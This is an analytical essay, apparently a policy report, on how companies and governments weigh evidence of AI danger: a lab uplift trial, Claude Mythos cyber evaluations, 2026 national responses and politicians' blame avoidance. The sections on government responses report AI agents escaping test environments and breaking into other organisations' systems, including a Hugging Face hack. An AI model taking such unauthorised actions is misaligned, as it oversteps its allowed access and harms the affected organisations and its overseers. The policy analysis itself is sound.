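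The result surprised most forecasters. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecaster had expected 27% of the AI group to succeed. Superforecasters expected 16%, which was closer to the result than the 40% virologists expected. Yet the result changed forecasters' view of the wider danger only a little. Their median estimate of the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

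Whether that change matters depends on what the safeguards cost. Suppose, with invented figures, that they cost $20 million a year and would prevent 5% of the loss from a $1 trillion outbreak. They are then worth having under the threshold rule if the risk is above 0.04%, so the trial does not change the decision. If they cost ten times as much, the threshold rises to 0.4%, and they are not worth having at either estimate. The forecasters said they would raise their estimate to 0.7% if a later trial found a 25% success rate with AI and 5% without, which would justify even the more expensive safeguards.

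The trial makes it less likely that Opus 4 needed its extra protections, but it does not show that Anthropic was wrong to add them. It is weaker evidence about ChatGPT agent, because the models that Hong and colleagues list include o3 but not ChatGPT agent.

### Results that are out of date when they appear

Hong and colleagues published their results almost eight months after the trial began. According to METR, AI companies launched four leading models during the trial. Participants got access to two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, but only in the trial's later weeks. Anthropic released another model, Claude Opus 4.6, in the month the results came out.

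A company usually has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, including preparation. METR proposes running such trials perhaps twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that companies can run on every model. This would help, but if each trial took as long to start and publish as Active Site's, the newest results would always be about models from 8 to 14 months earlier.

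The delay weakens reassuring results more than alarming ones. If a trial finds that AI greatly helps novices, later models will probably help them at least as much. A finding that AI barely helps applies only to the models tested, and it becomes a less useful guide to later models as they improve.

Researchers at SecureBio and the think tank RAND have since examined why the AI group did so poorly. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that the 2025 models often gave wrong advice on a planning step that needed no laboratory skill. The original analysis had suggested that 56 participants got this step right, but their notebooks showed that only 29 had made choices that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 (41%) succeeded at the task. The researchers also found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes.

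*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), also from SecureBio, argues that a lack of hands-on experience is weak protection because the simplest misuse of biology requires only basic laboratory skills. Both articles make it plausible that a new trial would find a larger effect. But the 29 who planned correctly may also have been the more capable participants, so the 41% could overstate how well everyone else would do with better advice. Before the reanalysis, forecasters had expected a repeat in 2026 to find only a 7% success rate with AI.

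METR concluded that companies should build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because good classifiers take months to develop. This supports Anthropic's decision to start early. METR accepts some months of higher risk while evidence comes in, provided that the company can tighten its safeguards later. A company can do that if the model runs on its own computers, but it can't take back a model that people have downloaded.

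### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not put it on general sale. According to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, only a few major technology companies got access, through Project Glasswing. They were to find and fix weaknesses in important software before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic was confident about the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws, which it described as a leap, but how much harm attackers would do with that ability was uncertain.

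Restricting access was a bigger step than adding classifiers. Anthropic gave up sales and offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, and most defenders had no access to Mythos.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* reviewed the public evidence in June 2026. Across about fifteen tests, mostly of exploiting known flaws, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the recent trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. The harmless launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which some sceptics cited because it scored about as well, is only weak evidence about Mythos. Several of those comparisons used an early version of Mythos or tests that both models had nearly maxed out.

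Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos was much better at finding flaws. In May, the number of serious flaws recorded at 21 large organisations was 262% above its 2025 level, but the companies were also spending far more to find them. In curl, which is widely used and heavily checked software, Mythos found just one minor flaw. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that Mythos did better than earlier tools.

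The UK government's AI Security Institute had early access to Claude Mythos Preview. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called the model a step up over earlier ones. But Quinn reported for the news site DIGIT that the institute could not say whether Mythos could attack well-defended systems, which was close to the question Anthropic most needed to answer.

In June Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, which did modestly better on hacking tests. Epoch AI concluded that if abilities like these became widely available, people would probably have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. That is a good reason to give defenders a head start, but a head start helps only if they fix the flaws they find.

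OpenAI faced a similar decision in August over Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's top threshold for hacking, "Critical", covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. It had reached its conclusion after only a few days of tests. A standard that calls for action when a danger can't be ruled out lets a company act on preliminary results, so it can keep up with new models, which a laboratory trial can't.

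### Companies as judges of their own models

Outsiders have trouble checking the precautions AI companies take, so a company can take credit for safeguards that do little. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critical review of OpenAI's system card, calls the company's security standard so vague that a claim to have met it is "basically unfalsifiable from the outside". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* similarly complains that it is unclear how reliable the safeguards against misuse have to be.

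Outside testing partly answers the objection. SecureBio and the AI Security Institute tested models themselves, and the Active Site trial was independent of any single company. However, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial and had a seat on its advisory board, though it had no authority over the trial's design.

A company may also gain from seeming dangerous, because customers could take "too dangerous to release" to mean "better than anything else". Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes a sceptic who suspected hype and objected that nobody outside the company could evaluate the model. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, the AI researcher Yann LeCun dismissed the reaction to Mythos as "drama" and argued that smaller or cheaper models could do similar things. Epoch AI's review partly supports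 LeCun's claim about finding flaws, but not about exploiting them.

Anthropic's announcement was weak evidence on its own, much like Churchill's warning to Stalin, because a company seeking publicity might have made it whether or not the danger was real. The results from outside testers deserve more weight. Companies also have an incentive to understate danger, since safeguards cost money and annoy customers, and an understated danger would attract less attention than an exaggerated one.

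Companies can change their promises. In April 2025, three months before it launched ChatGPT agent, OpenAI issued a second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, but would now consider releasing a high-risk model after taking steps to reduce the danger, and even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released something similar.

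The exception for rivals has some logic, because withholding a dangerous tool prevents less harm when another is already on sale, and this raises the action threshold. But the exception also ties OpenAI's limit to its least careful competitor, and if every company adopted it, a single release could loosen all their limits at once. SB 53 would not stop a company from making such a change.

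## How national governments answered the AI warnings of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and into other organisations' computers. In September, some of the companies' researchers warned that AI could kill everyone. Governments had to respond both to documented break-ins and to forecasts that nobody could confirm. Few national officials asked for proof, and most of those who resisted binding rules gave other reasons.

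### The warnings of September

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September after about three years of AI research there and at OpenAI. *'A gamble with our lives'* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that he wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He claimed that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives admitted this fear only in private. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026).

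A critic in Fortune (2026) objected that Coxon had shared no emails, screenshots or specific examples of leaders ignoring a danger. That is a fair complaint about his evidence, but his sincerity is harder to doubt. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports that he told Axios he had left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed him and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at over 10%. Hubinger's support confirms that some people building AI hold this belief, but does not show that it is right.

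The break-ins were better evidence because outsiders could check them. In July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, an incident OpenAI called a "warning shot". By the end of September, Anthropic had reported four cases of its models entering other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta had disclosed an incident of its own. According to Eastern Eye, the UK's AI Security Institute also reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test.

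These incidents were still ambiguous warnings. Eastern Eye also reports that one company said it had deliberately run its models without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, and partly blamed badly configured test environments. This explanation is plausible, but similar failures at several companies and a government institute make an isolated mistake unlikely. Even if poor security explains every failure, it is not very reassuring that the organisations testing these models could not contain them.

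On 21 September a UN-backed scientific panel on AI cited the Hugging Face hack and described current safeguards as "unravelling". *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) describes the panel's warning and that week's UN debate. Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for much stricter rules. Two days later, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urged governments not to wait for another warning shot.

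### Irving's argument that the answers will come too late

Geoffrey Irving was chief scientist at the AI Security Institute and now holds the same post at Resolution, a new research organisation. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (3 October 2026), he put the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. He expects people's actions over the next two to ten years to decide the outcome.

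He meant the figure, which he did not claim was precise, to show that several of the most basic debates about AI remain open. He argued that nobody can expect to settle them before it is too late to change course, so he wants governments to act despite the uncertainty and thinks it is time to pause AI development.

People still disagree about how soon superintelligence could arrive. AI models are much better at tasks with answers that are easy to check than at "fuzzy" tasks that need judgement and long-term planning. If that gap lasts, superintelligence could be 10 to 20 years away. Irving told Tom Reed in an interview that he hoped this was right, but thought people were relying on it too much and that superintelligence could arrive within two or three years.

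People also disagree about whether the companies' safety methods will keep working as models improve. Irving thinks they might, but all the evidence comes from models that are still worse than people in important respects. Nobody can test the methods on a superhuman model until one exists, and by then a failure might be impossible to reverse.

If tests on today's models can't show that a superhuman model would be safe, they can't show that it would be dangerous either. A list of open questions also doesn't imply a 50% chance of extinction. Suppose there are three independent questions, each with an even chance of a bad answer. The probability of extinction is 12.5% if it requires all three bad answers, and 87.5% if any one is enough. Any estimate therefore depends on a judgment about how the questions combine, and experts disagree about that too.

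But the argument about timing doesn't depend on the 50% figure. An official who accepts it still has to decide whether the danger is likely enough to justify a measure as drastic as a pause. The benefit of a pause would also depend on what researchers achieved in the extra time. Irving wants them to try a much wider range of methods for making AI safe, but nobody knows how many years that would take.

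Climate science offers some support for his view that agreement comes slowly. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much human carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet. Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, dates the scientific consensus on global warming to about eighty years later. She considers this slowness part of how science works, because scientists accept only evidence strong enough to convince people who started with different views. Some disputes move faster. Chemists warned in 1974 that certain refrigerants and spray-can gases could destroy the ozone layer, and governments agreed to limit them in 1987. But even thirteen years would be too long if Irving is right about the next two to ten years.

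### Cautions from Chatham House and Brookings

*Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026), from the British institute Chatham House, advises governments to take Anthropic's warning seriously, but not to use it as cover for entrenching American AI companies or escalating the rivalry with Beijing. For example, an expensive licensing system might make AI safer while also protecting the largest companies from new competitors. An official who shares this concern could still accept the warning and choose a different measure.

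A 2025 article from the American think tank Brookings noted that policymakers tended to dismiss fears about human extinction as overblown and speculative, and that governments had paid less attention to them at that year's AI summit in Paris. The article called this "all to the good" for the time being, because time and money were limited and other AI risks were more urgent, but added that policymakers still needed to understand the long-term threat.

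That order of priorities was reasonable in 2025, but the break-ins have since weakened the case for it. Securing test environments would help against both ordinary hacking and a loss of control, so officials now have to choose between them less often. By September 2026, *Is the AI existential threat real* had gathered Brookings scholars' views on which regulations could prevent the risks.

Another Brookings article describes the EU's AI Act and parts of President Biden's executive order on AI as well-intentioned but flawed, partly because their drafters rushed to prevent harm and set arbitrary thresholds. Early rules will often have arbitrary thresholds, since nobody yet knows where the danger begins. That is a better reason to make the rules easy to change than to have none.

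### The United States: from dismissal to the White House Accord

In 2025 senior US officials dismissed such warnings. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". In August David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, said that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". He argued that the leading models were similar in ability and that none had pulled far ahead by improving itself.

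In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that too many people were pretending AI could not threaten humanity. *New AI battle* (Axios, 2025) describes the public argument that followed. Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025). He meant that the company was frightening people to get rules that would suit it.

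Sacks's claim in August was at least about evidence, though it had the same weakness as Lofgren's case against SB 1047. The absence of a sudden leap by 2025 is fairly weak evidence about what later models will do. His accusation in October was about Anthropic's motives, and it could be true even if the danger is real.

By the following June the administration was acting more cautiously than it had spoken. The White House set up a voluntary system that can give the government up to 30 days of early access to new models. That month the Commerce Department also forced Anthropic to take two new models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, offline (Scribner, 2026, *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario*). The department was presumably worried about what Mythos could do, since it later returned in a limited form with added safeguards. Both models had come out that same month, which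 left little time to collect conclusive evidence about them.

On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's new name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. The agreement fills a single page, with the signatures on another. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of checks that it sets out for developers of the most advanced models:

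- internal controls on a model's abilities and behaviour, during training and in use;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the others' reports and makes sure that problems get fixed.

The controls must cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and companies should make sure their models do not hack other systems. Mascellino links this clause to the recent disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI.

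*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". The agreement created no legal duties. Sacks now credited the companies with "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the agreement only "a start". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance preferred to work with AI companies rather than regulate them. But Trump told reporters that he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety.

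On 3 December, the White House announced that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The auditors will therefore start work about a month before there are agreed minimum standards to check against, though they can still examine whether a company does what it promised. On outside audits, the voluntary agreement goes further than California's SB 53, which doesn't require them, but a company that breaks its promise faces no fine.

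Some members of Congress wanted to go much further. On 3 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would permanently ban the development of superintelligent AI, with prison sentences of up to 20 years. It would also pause other advanced AI development until a new regulator had set safety rules. A more modest bill, from Representatives George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan, would have a federal agency monitor how developers use AI to do AI research, which would produce some of the missing evidence about self-improving AI.

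### China: strong language and a planned law

In November *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* According to the essay, the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, as reported in the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026).

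Earlier that month, China's economic planning agency announced that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as the Chinese news site ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (November 2026).

Neither the essay nor the announcement made action depend on proof of harm. Few senior American officials would have spoken of a threat to human survival that autumn. But the essay had no legal force, and the announcement did not specify what the law would require. A law that mostly concerned record-keeping would be a much smaller step than the language in *Qiushi* suggests. Meanwhile, Chinese companies kept publishing capable models for anyone to download, and no later law can recall the copies already downloaded.

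### The European Union: a delay for lack of standards

The EU already had a binding law, the AI Act, but in July 2026 it postponed some of the law's main duties, which apply to *high-risk* systems such as AI that employers use to choose among job applicants. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus moved these duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the first of these duties would have applied.

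When the European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it said the technical standards companies needed to follow the rules were not ready. It also wanted to make compliance cheaper. Neither reason involves doubt about the danger. Under the threshold rule, missing standards raise the cost of a measure and reduce the harm it prevents, so even someone who thinks the danger is serious can defend the delay. However, standards bodies may work more slowly once a deadline has moved.

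The delay also came before the September warnings, so it was not an answer to them. It left in place the separate duties on general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025. Those duties include assessing and reducing severe risks from the most capable models, which is much closer to what Coxon and Irving were worried about.

The same amendment added a ban, effective December 2026, on "nudification" apps, which produce fake nude images of people. The EU could act quickly because the harm was well documented and the apps had little legitimate use, but we can't tell from one ban whether the strong evidence or the apps' limited legitimate use mattered more.

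### The United Nations: calls for control and an American refusal

On 21 September Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that people must keep control of AI, as Aguirre recounts. The next day António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for "responsible pacing" of AI, and Presidents Macron of France and Stubb of Finland pressed for stronger controls. Singapore proposed a UN convention on AI safety. On 23 September Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Clément Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, briefed the Security Council and asked for common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents.

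These leaders evidently thought that the existing evidence justified international action. Some of them could also say so more easily. Finland and Norway have no company that trains the most capable models, so limits on those models would burden them much less than the United States. By the threshold rule, they need less evidence to support the same measure.

Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, which was already his administration's position. A year earlier, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios had told the Security Council that the United States "totally rejects" efforts by international bodies to impose global governance on AI, according to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*. The administration argued that countries should keep control of their own AI policies, a view a country could hold even if it fully accepted the danger. The Star's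 *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported on 2 October that Trump had also turned down calls for such cooperation. Rivalry with China has been a common argument in Washington against slowing American companies.

The refusal limits what other countries can achieve. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) proposes that Britain use its presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, to seek global protections against a loss of control over AI, but adds that Britain would need the support of both the United States and China.

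### Whether governments asked for conclusive evidence

The table sorts these responses by the reason that officials gave.

| Position | Who took it | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| There is no evidence of the danger | Sacks, in August 2025 | The White House pursued no binding safety rules |
| The evidence is too weak for binding rules | No clear example in 2026; Lofgren argued this about SB 1047 in 2024 | – |
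| The evidence justifies voluntary steps | Trump and the companies, in the Accord | Outside auditors due by 31 December 2026 |
| Objections unrelated to evidence | Trump and Kratsios on international governance; the European Commission on missing standards | The US rejected a global scheme; the EU delayed high-risk duties |
| The danger justifies stronger control | Guterres, Macron, Stubb and the 22 countries; Sanders and Casar | Speeches, a declaration and a bill |

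Trump does not fit neatly into one row. He never publicly based his preference for voluntary steps on the strength of the evidence, and he had other reasons to avoid binding rules, including American dominance in AI, which he treats as part of his legacy. The June order to Anthropic also shows that his administration would use compulsion against particular models.

Governments as a group, then, did not demand conclusive evidence, but a government can delay binding rules just as effectively without asking for proof. The Accord says it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law, but it does not state what would show that the time had come, and neither did Newsom's veto message. Without a stated test, an official can treat each new incident as serious but not serious enough to justify binding rules. Those who want such rules then still bear the burden of proof, without knowing what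 they have to prove.

The hacking incidents seem to have changed more minds than the forecasts of extinction did. The Accord has a clause about models that hack other systems, the UN panel cited the Hugging Face hack, and the essay in *Qiushi* refers to models that already show signs of escaping constraints. None of the three relies on Hubinger's 10% or Irving's 50%. Coxon himself thought the incidents had made it "more viable" for American companies to agree to slow down.

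Politics may explain part of the change. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), a September poll found that 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought slowing AI development would be good. Trump signed the Accord five weeks before congressional elections. But the White House set its deadlines for a month after the elections, so the agreement was probably more than a campaign gesture.

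The incidents also changed policy less than the signing ceremony suggested. In both 2025 and 2026 the administration opposed international governance and preferred to leave safety to the companies. It now accepted that the companies needed outside auditors, but the case for auditors was already strong. Suppose an official had put the chance of a serious loss of control at 10% before the summer, and thought such break-ins were three times as likely if that danger was real as if it was not. The news should have raised his estimate to 25%. An outside audit is such a light measure that it would probably have been worth taking at either figure.

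## Why politicians gain from waiting for certainty

An official who follows the threshold rule may still lose his job. Political scientists use the term *blame avoidance* when officials choose the option that will draw the least blame over the one that will do the most good. An official who wants to avoid blame may have reason to wait for proof even if he believes the warning.

### Why precautions attract blame

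In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986), Weaver argued that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about winning credit for popular ones. He attributed this to voters' *negativity bias*, their tendency to react more strongly to losses than to gains. Politicians who fear blame may keep a question off the agenda, find a scapegoat, pass the decision to someone else or join the winning side. In *Policy Leadership and the Blame Trap* (2013), Weaver added that politics dominated by attacks on opponents tends to end in stalemate.

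This bias especially affects precautions, because people notice the taxes and restrictions but nobody can identify the people a measure saved. Grabo thought intelligence agencies did their greatest service when a warning let leaders prevent an attack. Yet the people involved would probably never be able to prove during their careers that the warning had prevented an attack, and others might say there had been no threat.

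If a disaster comes, an official can try to blame his advisers. Grabo recalls a supervisor's complaint that whatever went wrong was always the fault of intelligence. An analyst who reminded an official of several earlier briefings might be told that "you did not say it often enough, or loud enough".

In a lecture titled *Risk and Government*, the political scientist Christopher Hood calls blame the risk that matters most in politics and bureaucracy. But he doesn't think avoiding blame is always bad. In *The Blame Game*, he argues that blame can help establish who is responsible. An official who stockpiles vaccine only because he fears an inquiry still protects people.

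### The official's own threshold

Suppose an official expects 3 units of blame for a measure that proves needless, 10 for a disaster after he did nothing, and none for a measure that proves justified. If the probability of the danger is p, he can expect an average of 3(1 − p) units of blame for acting and 10p for waiting. Acting therefore brings him less blame only if p is above 3/13, or about 23%. The light measure in the earlier invented example was worth taking if the probability was above 2%. Between 2% and 23%, the official can expect less blame for waiting, even though the public would be better off with the measure.

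Suppose a politician can say afterwards that nobody could have known, and this excuse cuts the blame for a disaster from 10 to 3. He will then act only if the chance of disaster is above 3/6, or 50%. Demanding proof can prepare the excuse, because an official who asked for conclusive evidence and didn't get it can later say so. But someone who sincerely wants better evidence makes the same request, so we can infer little about an official's motives from the request alone.

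Grabo's point strengthens the incentive to wait. If a successful measure looks needless, the official gets 3 units of blame for acting even when the danger was real, so his threshold for acting rises from 23% to 3/10, or 30%. If he also has the excuse, his expected blame for waiting is only 3p, so waiting is safer for him unless the danger is certain. He has a reason to act only when there is proof, because proof would remove the excuse.

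Fear of blame can also make officials act too readily. If a recent disaster has raised the expected blame for inaction from 10 to 100, the official in the first example will act when the risk exceeds about 3%, even if the measure is justified only above 20%. David Mathews reasoned similarly in 1976, concluding that no politician could defend having ignored a 2% risk of a pandemic.

The size of the first step matters too. Grabo expected officials to be most receptive to an early, tenuous warning when they could respond with a step such as a diplomatic initiative, and much less receptive when they had to call up reservists. If a needless first step would bring only half a unit of blame, the first official's threshold falls to about 5%.

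### What American voters rewarded

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending with votes for the president's party in more than 3,000 US counties across the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. It controlled for disaster damage, earlier votes and national trends. An increase in a county's relief spending from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for the president's party, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Spending on preparedness, such as flood defences, brought no detectable gain.

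From 1985 to 2004, the US federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million on preparedness. Yet preparedness seemed to be very good value. Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on it prevented about $15 of future damage, with a range of about $3 to $27 given the statistical uncertainty. An additional dollar would probably prevent less, since governments tend to fund the most urgent projects first.

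Voters didn't reward preparedness projects even when they began and ended within one presidential term, which suggests that the delay before the benefits arrive doesn't explain their indifference. Larger projects did no better. Relief won votes only when the money went directly to individuals, such as farmers who had lost crops. Grants to local governments for clearing debris had no such effect. Voters may therefore have been rewarding payments to themselves more than good disaster management.

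The study can't fully separate cause from effect, because presidents also sent more relief to counties that had supported them before. Its findings fit what happened in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina flooded the city in 2005. In late 2006, 30% of residents named repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two rebuilding priorities. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters there named hurricane protection as their top concern. The two questions differed, but the drop is large enough to suggest that preparing for the next disaster is popular for only a short time after the last one.

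### Whether voters really oppose prevention

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, challenge the idea that voters don't care about prevention. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69% wanted the government to give prevention priority over relief, and 20% wanted the reverse. The respondents also judged imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief. Spending more on prevention helped a governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. In a second survey, of 2,104 people in 2023, respondents again strongly preferred prevention, so the pandemic probably doesn't explain the result.

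People may give survey answers that sound responsible, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. Between 1990 and 2022, state legislatures put 11 referendums on disaster prevention to voters, who approved 82% of them. Voters approved 75% of all referendums referred by legislatures over a similar period. With only 11 cases, one more defeat would have lowered the 82% figure to 73%, but these results give no sign that voters particularly resist paying for prevention.

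Both studies can be right, because the survey told people what each governor had spent, whereas real voters seldom hear about a levee repair but often see news about relief. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes another study that attributed opposition to this spending to missing information or misconceptions, rather than to a lack of experience with disasters. Gilens and colleagues also cite evidence that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief than preparedness. If so, some politicians are waiting because they misjudge voters.

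Voters might reward preparation if it is publicised. In the late 1990s the federal programme Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to prepare for disasters together with local businesses and leaders. Between the 1996 and 2000 elections, the Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9 percentage points better in those counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra treat this as only suggestive, since the counties may have differed in other ways. The next administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the day of an earthquake near Seattle. The programme was later credited with limiting the earthquake's damage.

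### Distrust of the person who warns

Voters can have a sensible reason to punish a politician who spends heavily on prevention. In *Preventing Prevention*, Gailmard and Patty (2019) built a mathematical model of voters who are fully rational but cannot see politicians' motives. These voters know that their leaders spend too little on prevention, but they usually re-elect them and would punish leaders who spent more.

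A simpler invented case shows how this could happen. Suppose 80% of politicians are honest and spend heavily only when a danger is serious, which is one time in five. The other 20% are corrupt and always spend heavily, because the contracts go to their friends. A voter who sees heavy spending, and can't judge the danger, should raise their estimate of the chance that the politician is corrupt from 20% to about 56%. An honest politician who wants to keep his job then has a reason to spend too little.

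*Who Do You Trust?* describes an experiment that supports part of this account. Players could pay into a fund to prevent a simulated disaster, but only their leader knew how much was needed, and the leader could exaggerate. When leaders could profit from any excess, players trusted them less and paid in less. David Sacks similarly suspected Anthropic of exaggerating its warnings about AI for its own gain. One way to address that suspicion would be to use evaluators who gain nothing from AI rules.

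People may also misjudge the cost of prevention. An experiment in *Preferences for Prevention* (2023) found that people assume expensive problems have expensive solutions. Someone who assumes this could oppose a cheap precaution because the danger is large.

### Leaders who waited also paid a price

Acting early on Covid-19 did not obviously hurt politicians. New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, ordered a strict lockdown in March 2020, before the country had recorded a Covid death, and her party won an outright majority that October. But Britain's prime minister, Boris Johnson, also became more popular that spring, after acting late. Leaders often gain support at the start of a crisis whatever they do, so Ardern's victory is weak evidence that voters reward speed.

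Officials can lose their posts when an inquiry faults them for delay. In April 1974, six months after the Yom Kippur War, the Agranat Commission recommended removing David Elazar and Eli Zeira from their posts. It cleared Golda Meir, but she resigned within days amid public anger. Elazar lost his post even though he had argued for the largest mobilisation on the morning of the attack.

Punishment for delay can also come too late to affect the person who delayed. The UK inquiry published its criticism of Johnson's government more than three years after he left office, whereas David Sencer lost his job about two months after the swine flu vaccinations stopped. These few cases can't show which mistake usually harms officials more. But a minister who expects to leave office before any inquiry reports has less to fear from waiting.

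The excuse that nobody could have known may also protect officials less than they hope. Miller and Reeves found in *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?* that people think better of a leader who accepts responsibility for a crisis than of one who deflects blame, though leaders were still better off avoiding the crisis altogether. If the excuse doesn't reduce the blame at all, the threshold for the official in the first example goes back to 23%.

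### Who would be blamed over AI

The blame for a needless AI law would probably fall on a few identifiable politicians. A governor who signed one would hear from companies that said it had cost them business, as opponents of SB 1047 predicted. If an AI model helped someone cause a disaster, the blame would spread among the developer, the attacker, the federal government and the states. A governor who expected to receive only 2 of the 10 units of blame for inaction, and 3 for a needless law, would sign only if the chance of a disaster without the law seemed higher than 60%.

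Polls suggest that voters would accept some action. In the September 2026 poll, most Americans were worried about AI companies' safety efforts, and a smaller majority favoured slowing AI development. But the poll doesn't show how many would change their vote over AI, or would still favour slowing it once they felt the drawbacks. The findings on disaster spending call for caution, because the preference for prevention was clear in surveys but hard to find in presidential elections.

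### Changing what officials are blamed for

Agreeing in advance on a trigger for action, such as the second outbreak that Neustadt and Fineberg suggested for swine flu, can reduce the incentive to wait. An official who acts on the trigger can say that he followed the plan, which might cut his blame for a needless measure from 3 units to 1. If he ignores the trigger and disaster follows, he can hardly claim that nobody could have known. With 1 unit of blame for acting needlessly and 10 for failing to act before a disaster, his threshold for acting falls to about a 9% chance of disaster.

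Politicians may be willing to accept such triggers, because Weaver observed that they give up discretion to avoid blame, even when keeping it would let them claim credit. But an official who doesn't want to act could choose a trigger that will come too late. The danger may also take a form that nobody listed, as Egypt's limited attack did in 1973. Officials should therefore have to explain their choice of trigger to outsiders, and should remain free to act before it is met.

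Officials could also be required to record their reasons for not acting. They would state how likely they thought the danger was, what further evidence they expected and when they would reconsider. The record should also include dissenting opinions and the facts behind them, which Grabo advised policymakers to ask for. Officials should also state what finding would change their minds, which Newsom left out of his veto message.

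Such records could make officials more defensive. The Mandarin's *Politicians happy to blame public servants* describes a study in which performance data made elected officials more willing to hold public managers responsible, but only when the results were poor. If officials had to justify only inaction, they might take unnecessary measures to protect themselves, or discourage advisers from putting warnings in writing. Requiring them to justify costly measures as well would be fairer.

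Reviews should judge a decision by what the official knew at the time. This is difficult because reviewers know what happened next. Stewart Justman criticises the report on the 2007 shooting at Virginia Tech for listing "red flags" as if they had been clear beforehand. He makes a similar point about the 2009 shooting at Fort Hood, a US Army base. Surveillance had shown that the gunman was in contact with an extremist cleric, but not that he was planning an imminent attack.

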